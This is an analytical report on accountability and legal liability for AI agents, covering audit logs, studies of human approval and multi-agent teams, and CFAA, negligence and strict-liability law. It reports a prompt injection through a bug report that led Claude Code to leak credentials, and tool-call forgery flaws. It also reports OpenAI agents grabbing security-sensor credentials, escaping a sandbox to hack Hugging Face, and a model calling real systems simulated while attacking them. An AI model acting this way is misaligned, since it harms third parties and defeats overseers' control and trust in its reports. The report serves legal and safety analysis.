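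*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) claims that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". It calls for records that cover the system's whole life and let an investigator recover each action, check it against policy, attribute responsibility for it and trust that nobody has altered the evidence. The claim is slightly too strong, because the wholesaler's head of operations could apologise, refund the customer and lose a bonus without any log. But they couldn't explain what had happened, and explanation is a large part of accountability.

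For the wholesaler, the difference would look roughly like this:

| Question | The wholesaler's log | An adequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The sales manager | The inbox agent, for the sales manager |
| What changed? | Bank details | The old and new account numbers, and the tool that changed them |
| What led to it? | No entry | The email the agent had just read |
| Who authorised it? | No entry | The manager's standing instruction; nobody approved this change |
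| When? | 2:14 a.m. | 2:14 a.m. |
| Has anyone altered the entry? | Impossible to tell | An alteration would show |

The information in the fourth row matters most for accountability and is the easiest to lose. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, warns against logs in which one agent only summarises another's work. An entry such as "the agent decided X" no longer shows whether a person delegated that decision or the agent made it alone.

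Keeping a tamper-evident log of an agent's actions takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which such a log added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action, so a thousand recorded steps would take up about half a megabyte. Those figures cover writing the log but not reading it. OpenAI's later tests of its monitors on old records showed that it had fallen short in reading them.

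The agent should also be unable to edit its own log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a NIST centre has asked for this. The concern is realistic, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's security tool.

When several companies are involved, someone has to make their separate logs fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that task to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. It recommends that agent developers build the logging and that deployers protect the logs and monitor them for trouble. This division is sensible, though deployers can only protect records that the developer's product creates.

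### CoreBreak and instructions that nobody issued

Anyone relying on an audit trail also assumes that the events it records took place. At Black Hat, researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws they called CoreBreak, which undermined that assumption.

Ingber and Ivgi found that agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and the web hosting company Vercel could carry out a request to use a tool because it was correctly formatted, without verifying its source. In some cases the software carried out the request without running the model at all.

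Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security company Veracode and a long-serving member of Black Hat's review board, described the talk for the company. According to Wysopal, in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, the flaws ranged in severity from 6.3 to 8.6 on a ten-point scale because an attacker needed more access to exploit some than others. The fixes were similar in that tool requests now need evidence that ties them to the model's output or another trusted source.

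*CVE-2026-18830* (2026), AWS's bulletin about its own flaw, says the attacker had to be logged in and could reach only the tools the customer had connected. AWS fixed the flaw on its servers by 31 July, before the talk, and customers had nothing to install.

That is a good outcome, but it doesn't cover everyone. Wysopal writes that similar behaviour remains in Strands, an open-source kit for building agents, whose documentation describes it. AWS advises developers not to give untrusted people access to the stored conversation that the kit relies on. No fixed version exists, so a scanner that looks for outdated software won't raise an alert. Preventing harm is therefore left to whoever builds an agent with the kit, and they may never have read the documentation.

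A company hit by an attack like CoreBreak might blame the model, and its log might appear to support that, even though no model had done anything. The people to question would be those who wrote the software around the model.

### Roblox's limits outside the model

At the games company Roblox, by contrast, the model did run, and an attacker's text could mislead it. Roblox (2026) announced a Black Hat talk about an internal test in which a hidden instruction in a software bug report led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to upload the company's credentials to a public site. Roblox's security software, which monitors programs on employees' computers, detected nothing because a normal program had made a normal network request, so its accurate record of the event did not reveal the attack.

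Roblox responded with limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. According to Wysopal, these included sandboxes, a gateway between employees and the models, and network controls that can cut an agent off from live systems. SC Media reported that Emily Choi-Greene, chief executive of ClearlyAI, recommended the same approach at BSides Las Vegas and told the audience to "assume that the model will eventually be manipulated". Roblox's speakers also promised to discuss three problems that sandboxes alone cannot solve.

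Limits outside the model, such as network rules, also help with accountability because a company can find out who wrote them and when. There is no such decision to trace when a particular email manipulates a model.

Both demonstrations used real software, which makes them more convincing than a laboratory model. But they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because Ingber and Ivgi were looking for flaws and Roblox described a single internal test.

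### Whether people who approve actions supervise them

Many deployers ask a person to approve at least the risky actions an agent takes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The largest experiment also comes from Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which they approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through, the vendor replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the dangerous command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

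Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that the check had missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 dangerous commands through.

Anthropic ran this study to justify replacing human approval with its own product, so the result warrants some caution. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the machine. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. An engineer protecting a real customer database might do better than 13.6%, but probably not when tired.

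Data from real use shows a similar pattern. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run commands. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. People seem willing to review something they can understand, and less willing to keep reviewing commands after they have seen dozens.

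Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose automatic mode.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting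 things and reading private data.

The third group saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but its rate of stopping unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed every request individually. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

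Eighteen requests are too few to tire most people, so the participants presumably approved the actions because they looked reasonable. Some may even have welcomed them, since Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if it was helpful, and the inbox and money weren't the participants' own. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan compares them as wholes and doesn't attribute the gap to a single feature.

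*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it displayed a technical command without explaining its effect on the files. The reports illustrate how human review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people who lost nothing don't file reports.

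*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. If the wholesaler's agent had asked "Update bank details for this customer?", the sales manager would have seen a routine request, because the question doesn't mention that the new details had arrived in an unverified email.

Software professionals described similar trouble in the survey and interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They said they gave up on reviewing agents' actions because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. The paper cautions software companies against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because users may only be trying to meet a deadline. It suggests that each request should show whether the user could undo the action.

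Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment gives some reason to doubt that advice, but the advice is defensible if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to think. When a company asks for approval 50 times a day, the approvals are mostly a formality.

### The "moral crumple zone"

Those signatures can later determine who is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can do the same for an automated system, absorbing the blame for a failure they barely controlled and so protecting the technology's reputation.

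Elish's first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about the blocked equipment that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

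A later example in the same article is closer to an AI agent. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while the software was in control. Within days the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver may well have been looking down, and Elish does not deny that operators make mistakes, but objects that attention shifts to them from the people who designed the system and chose its settings.

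Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed in the first days after an accident, before anyone has investigated further. Elish chose these few well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed.

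Better audit trails could make the problem worse. If the record names the person who approved each action, investigators will find that name first, and the employee who clicked "approve" on the 51st request of the day will look like the person who authorised the damage. A fair record would also include what the employee saw and how many other requests they had handled that day, so that whoever designed the approval process has to answer for it too.

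Removing the human approver shifts accountability for failures but doesn't settle who holds it. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used Anthropic's automated check by default. When the check misses something, the user can reasonably say that Anthropic chose that default.

### Agents that leave safety to one another

People are often slower to help in a group than alone because each assumes that someone else will act, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents behave similarly.

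In the main task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

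With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. They missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models did 12 to 17 points worse in teams. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team.

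Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often did not discover that it would miss patients. When they did, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to treat it as somebody else's job. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. Each agent was arguably doing what it should, since people don't want an agent to rewrite its colleagues' work without permission.

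Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review one another's work (even with instructions to look for safety problems), telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager.

Naming one coding agent as safety lead worked much better. The lead had to make sure the whole program met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. Across the five models, this raised the sepsis detection rate by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, although the effect was uneven on two of them. Combining a lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable arrangement and raised the rate by about 32 points. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the success to "awareness" of the safety goal and "authority" to pursue it.

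This is the best experimental evidence that clearly assigning responsibility prevents harm, but it comes from a narrow setting. The patient records were synthetic, every agent was a Claude model, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts what each agent had tested or ignored. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work. The safer programs also cost more because they treated more patients, and a real hospital might overrule a safety lead for that reason.

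An AI that serves as safety lead can't be accountable for its task, so a deployer that copies this arrangement still needs a person who answers for the AI's decisions.

### How people divide the blame

When an agent causes harm, many people blame the agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked an AI system to make money and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the AI to be more of a cause and more blameworthy than the user. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome, giving it an average rating of 68 and the user 38. But the story included only the user and the AI, so participants couldn't blame the company that built the system or the one that deployed it.

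In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an AI's share of the blame when the AI can't be assigned any. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each juror read two stories from a set of four, which included one about an AI system that deletes business data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company offering the system, its user and the AI. The jurors then divided the fault again after learning that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault.

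In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One participant gave it 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company. Participants blamed the AI more often in the two stories where the company had helped cause the harm, so some may have used "the AI" to mean the company's product.

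If so, the company should have received the AI's share in the second round. But in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. One participant who had given the AI 15% raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and lowered the company's from 40% to 30%. Where a victim's compensation falls in proportion to their fault, that change would cost the victim $15,000 on a $100,000 loss.

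The figure of 71 overstates the shift, because some blame moves away from the company even when everyone's share is scaled up in proportion. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the victim or the user still gained more than their proportional share in 26 of 95 verdicts. Some of those 26 may reflect ordinary changes of mind, since no group answered twice with the AI left in. The participants also read short stories by themselves, whereas real jurors hear evidence for days and argue with one another.

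The wholesaler would probably count as the user in these stories, because it set the agent's task and another company supplied the model. It could therefore get more blame than its choices deserve. The customer could also be blamed too much, for having an email address that a thief could imitate.

### The information and power to act

The experiments cover different subjects, but they suggest that naming a responsible party helps only if that party has the information and the power to act. Anthropic's testers had some power because they could refuse any command, but the late requests gave them little reason to look closely. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but had poor instruments. Srinivasan's safety lead could test the whole program and change any part of it, and did much better than an ordinary team.

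Giving everyone the information and power to fix a problem may not be enough to get it fixed. When Srinivasan and colleagues told all eight coding agents to fix any safety problem they saw, each could have run the tests and made the repair, but the gap remained. Assigning the job to one agent also matters. An office policy that "AI safety is everyone's responsibility" probably has the same weakness.

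How well this carries over to companies is uncertain. An agent acting as safety lead can read all its colleagues' code in minutes and isn't deterred by the risk of annoying senior staff. A human owner may have dozens of agents to oversee and a boss pressing for a quick release. That person would need access to the logs, enough time to read them and permission to stop an agent without asking anyone first.

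That rules out the wholesaler's sales manager, whose name was in the log but who didn't know the agent was using their account. The head of operations is a better choice, as long as someone in IT can explain the records to them. At OpenAI, the on-call staff on 27 June knew far more than Anthropic's testers, but the company later had to clarify who could stop a run.

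## What existing law says about liability

A court can't fine an AI agent or order it to pay compensation, because the agent is not a legal person and owns nothing. When an agent breaks into a computer system, a prosecutor or victim has to find a person or business that is legally liable. That may be the model developer, the deployer or the person who set the task, but for some kinds of harm, existing law may not make anyone liable.

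The answer matters more in the United States because the government has chosen to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. If existing law is to keep companies careful, their lawyers should be able to tell them roughly what an intrusion would cost, but at the moment they mostly can't.

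### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. It applies to "protected" computers, which include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and in practice nearly every machine on the internet. Companies count as persons under the Act, so a prosecutor could charge one.

The simplest relevant offence, in section 1030(a)(2), is intentionally accessing such a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Section 1030(a)(5) covers damage, which means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Under part (B), it is a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage by doing so. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A first offence under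 part (B) carries up to five years in prison if it also causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers.

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argued in August that a company could be reckless in this sense if it sets a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disables the model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside world, even a restricted one. That is a fair description of what OpenAI did, and it sounds reckless. OpenAI built those safeguards because it knew what its models could do without them.

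"Recklessly" applies only to the damage, which is a problem for Ballard Spahr's theory. The access must still be intentional, and a company can be very careless about its sandbox without intending to enter anyone else's servers. Part (C) of the same section punishes intentional unauthorised access that causes damage and loss, even if the person was not reckless about the damage. A prosecutor who could prove intentional access would therefore hardly need the theory, and without that proof the case would fail under either part.

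Whether there was damage is also somewhat unclear. Copying test solutions from a server doesn't obviously impair them, but altering one of Hugging Face's private collections probably impairs it.

Cohen and colleagues cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia let a claim go ahead against a car maker whose remote software update had allegedly caused unintended damage. Their other case is the better comparison because it concerns a program that spread without further direction from its creator, whereas Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars.

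### The student who released a worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, from a machine at MIT to hide where it came from. Morris wanted the worm to spread unnoticed, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally didn't copy itself there if it did. To stop other programmers from fooling this check, he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having a copy.

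One in seven turned out to be far too often, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Dealing with the worm cost each place between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended to cause harm as well as to gain access. The Second Circuit rejected this in *United States v. Morris* (1991) and upheld his conviction, which carried a sentence of three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The court held that "intentionally" in the version of the law then in force applied to the access and not to the damage. A person who launches a program that acts by itself can therefore be guilty even if it does much more harm than they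 planned. This gives Ballard Spahr's argument some support.

But Morris did intend the access. The worm exploited holes in other programs and guessed passwords to enter computers where Morris had no account. It made no difference that he didn't choose each computer, because he designed the worm to get into other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, built a sandbox to keep its agents out of them. The Second Circuit also quoted a Senate report showing that Congress had not wanted to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and leaving a hole in a sandbox is most naturally described as careless.

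A closer comparison would be a student who tested a worm on a closed network but forgot to unplug one cable. That student would have had a much better defence than Morris, at least for a first incident.

### What the company knew

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the OpenAI incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports this remark. It also reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not consider bringing a CFAA charge under the present statute.

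They don't really disagree about the law. US companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, so an employee's intent can count as the company's. Nobody has established such a rule for software. Ohm's substitution of a person for the software shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds human intent, which the real case lacks.

Justice Department policy makes a charge even harder to bring, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI did not learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after they had reached Hugging Face's production systems.

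Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that this excuse won't work indefinitely. The first company could plead ignorance, but after the second, third or fourth incident, companies know what their models can do. This argument is persuasive about recklessness but weaker about intent, because a haulage firm knows that one of its lorries will crash sooner or later and still doesn't intend the crash.

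A prosecutor might have more success with wilful blindness, the rule that people can't escape a charge by deliberately avoiding the facts that would make them guilty. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from another US law firm, suggests the rule could apply to a company that avoids asking how its agents complete their tasks. Ignored warnings and disabled controls would be relevant evidence. OpenAI had both, since employees had raised monitoring in their emails and the company had removed safeguards. But the executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly, which sounds more like impatience than fear of what the monitors would find.

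The warning signs of May and June never reached the leaders of OpenAI's July response, which may also affect liability. US courts have disagreed about whether to combine what separate employees know and treat it as the company's knowledge. If a court refused to, a company whose staff never talk to each other could be safer from prosecution than one that passes warnings on, which would reward companies for making the "many hands" problem worse.

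British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent to secure unauthorised access. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be a separate offence.

### Orders and bills

In June, before any of these incidents became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order that set up voluntary testing of new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws when someone "utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer. It specifically mentions "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully, if someone then uses the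 data for a criminal or other unlawful purpose.

The order makes a prosecution more likely where existing law already applies. A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first but can't change the elements of a crime. The order's wording ("utilizes" and "employing") also fits a criminal who uses an agent much better than a company whose agent escaped. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face exposure that "did not exist just a few months ago". Hugging Face can't use the order to force a prosecution, because the order states that it creates no rights anyone could enforce against the government.

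Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the elements of liability under the CFAA, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. State attorneys general could also bring cases.

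Every leading model can hack to some extent, so developers could hardly deny that they should have known theirs could. A case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a better question than whether anybody intended the access. But reasonableness is also the ordinary test for carelessness, and prison, which Murphy has spoken of for executives, is a harsh penalty for misjudging it when the field has no agreed standard. The bill's prospects are uncertain, since Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for new AI regulation as at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House.

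### When the victim sues under the CFAA

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator. It is useful to a hacked company mainly because the definition of loss covers the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost to an interruption of service. These are the costs Hugging Face would have had.

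The victim usually needs to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. An investigation by a few engineers would easily cost more than that, but the losses of the customer who lost a place in a pilates class would fall far short. The victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face would have until July 2028.

The problem of intent also arises in civil claims, because a claimant who must show a "violation" has to prove the same breach of the Act as a prosecutor, though to a lower standard of proof. Congress has also excluded claims for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". If Hugging Face argued that OpenAI had trained its models badly or built an insecure sandbox, OpenAI would cite that exclusion.

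Hugging Face could reply that its complaint is about how OpenAI ran a test, not how OpenAI designed a product, and that recklessness is worse than negligence. Both replies seem reasonable, but Hugging Face would still have to show that the access was intentional.

The Act works better against a company that deliberately sends its agent somewhere. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser logged in to Amazon customers' accounts with the customers' permission and shopped for them. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. According to Alston & Bird, the court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, though the order is on hold while Perplexity appeals. The court focused on the continued access after Amazon had withdrawn permission, and didn't consider whether a person had directed each visit.

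This helps businesses that deal with other people's agents, because a clear written refusal gives the deployer knowledge that it can't later deny. Hugging Face had no chance to refuse, since it didn't know whose agents they were.

### Negligence

Negligence doesn't require intent. In California, where OpenAI is based, everyone has a duty to use ordinary care and is responsible for injuries caused by failing to do so, subject to limits set by the courts. A claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

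Romano Law, a US firm, lists factual questions that would affect such a claim after the Hugging Face incident, including what permissions the agents had, whether they needed external access, and how quickly the company responded. The last question is a problem for OpenAI, which responded slowly on 19 July and let a run continue on 27 June.

Causation would be easier to prove in some respects, since OpenAI has published a report tracing the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI could still argue that other people contributed, including users who left credentials exposed. In the wholesaler's case, the thief's crime comes between the careless connection and the loss, but courts don't usually excuse a defendant because of a third party's crime if the precaution should have prevented that crime.

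The main dispute would probably be over foreseeability. People are liable in negligence only for the sort of harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. OpenAI could argue that, as of early July, no company's agents were known to have broken out of a test and hacked a third party. The next company can't make that argument, and Mishcon de Reya wrote two days after OpenAI's announcement that another organisation in the same position might find it harder to plead ignorance, given the worldwide attention.

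The argument was already weak for OpenAI in July, because its staff had seen agents reaching the internet in May. Anthropic's position is slightly different, because its models had attacked real companies by April but it found out only when it searched its records in July. The question for Anthropic is whether it should have searched sooner.

Companies learned from the July incidents that capable models on hacking tests, with the usual safeguards off, may go after real targets. The incidents are weak evidence that a wholesaler could have foreseen a mistake by an agent that reads its inbox. But the wholesaler would still have trouble arguing that the mistake was unforeseeable, because cyber agencies in five countries had warned businesses about agents with excessive permissions.

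### What a precaution is worth

In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Under this formula, a defendant is careless not to take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

Suppose a company plans a week of hacking tests and could pay $30,000 for people and software to monitor the agents live. If an agent escapes, it will cost other companies $4 million. Monitoring would catch three out of four escapes before they did any harm.

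| | If the company could reasonably expect a 0.2% risk | If it should expect a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without monitoring | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected loss with monitoring | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss that monitoring prevents | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Is it careless not to monitor? | Probably not | Yes |

The monitoring pays for itself once the risk is above 1%. The two columns differ only in how large a sensible company should believe the risk is, and publicity about earlier incidents changes that. Because the $4 million loss falls on other people, a company that counted only its own losses would skip the monitoring in both columns, which negligence law is meant to correct.

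Some precautions take so little effort that skipping them is hard to defend even when harm is unlikely. For example, failing to tell agents to stay out of other people's systems is harder to defend than not having a team watch the agents all night.

In real cases, juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows *P*. A defendant's lawyer could point to the very low rate of harmful runs in Anthropic's first search, and the victim's lawyer to the much higher rate in the UK institute's test. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that a claimant would have to show negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and norms for what is reasonable are still emerging. But he thinks negligence law can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

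### Losses that are only financial

Even a clearly careless company may owe nothing for some losses. Courts in the United States and England are generally willing to award compensation for injury or damaged property, but they are much more reluctant when the only loss is money, because one accident could then produce claims from an almost unlimited number of people.

In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near Los Angeles that lost customers after a gas leak at a storage site drove thousands of residents from their homes. The businesses could not recover those losses in negligence because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property.

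Hugging Face's losses were presumably mostly staff time, investigators' fees and the cost of replacing credentials. It could argue that it was the direct target, not a business harmed indirectly, and that the altered data was damaged property. Courts disagree on whether data counts as property for this purpose. The rule also has exceptions, notably where the two sides had a special relationship, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had none as far as this test was concerned, even though OpenAI was also a customer.

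Both main legal routes are difficult for a hacked company. The CFAA covers its losses only if the access was intentional, and negligence law, which requires only carelessness, may not cover them. California avoided some of these difficulties when it sued OpenAI in November, because a state can bring claims such as public nuisance and unfair competition.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. US courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, where a serious risk remains however careful people are. Someone whose blasting breaks a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if they were careful.

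*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues for putting AI in this category. It concedes that the data taken in the reported hacks was "fairly benign" but warns about more sensitive targets. The comparison with blasting is reasonable for a hacking test with the safeguards off, because few companies run such tests and they can seriously harm strangers. It is a poor fit for the wholesaler's inbox agent, because offices everywhere use similar software and a login with fewer permissions would have made the agent quite safe.

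Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. They very likely will regard it that way, because so many businesses use it. A court could consider the dangerous test separately from the useful product, but it would then need to decide how dangerous a test has to be for strict liability to apply.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. A good argument for holding developers primarily responsible is that they can fix a weakness once for all their customers, who would otherwise each have to find it separately. But in the wholesaler's case, the cheapest precaution was a separate login,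 which only the wholesaler could have set up.

Lior also thinks claimants can make their case without knowing what happened inside a model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is less natural with agents, because there is no equivalent sign of fault that everybody recognises. Breaking into a stranger's server is nearly as clear, but changing a customer's bank details in response to an email isn't, since the same action is correct when the email is genuine.

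A more radical proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would treat whatever an AI does as an act of the company that deployed it. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. OpenAI would then be treated as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself, as in Ohm's thought experiment.

The proposal's best argument is that companies should spend money on reducing harm rather than on paperwork that makes them look blameless. Ballard Spahr advises companies to record every decision about safeguards before making it, including the risks, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it, because such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. A company could keep thorough records and still run a dangerous test. But the records would name the people who approved it,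 and OpenAI has not yet named anyone who approved the decision to restart its tests in July. Under no-fault liability, a company would pay regardless of what its records showed, so it would have less legal reason to write down who decided what.

Deciding whether an AI had intent would also be difficult. The court would presumably rely on the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic's PyPI case shows the problem with that, since the model described real systems as simulated while it attacked them. A simpler version of the rule would hold the deployer liable for unauthorised access by its agent, regardless of the agent's state of mind.

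### California's AB 316

Companies have occasionally tried to avoid liability by blaming their software. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he claimed it, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California senators considering a bill to rule out this kind of defense, described the case and noted that no defendant was known to have succeeded with such an argument.

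California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to developers, deployers, and people who use an agent at home, such as Andrew Bird.

Business groups worried that the bill could stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. A late amendment clarified that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people or companies.

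AB 316 leaves companies other ways to contest liability. A company in California cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and in many cases both arguments would describe the same events. The manufacturer of Matthias's adaptive lift, for example, could still argue that the lift's behaviour was unpredictable. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue, so the claimant must still prove everything else in a negligence case. Companies can also still blame each other, provided that they do not blame the agent. The wholesaler could blame the connector, and the supplier could blame the wholesaler's IT department.

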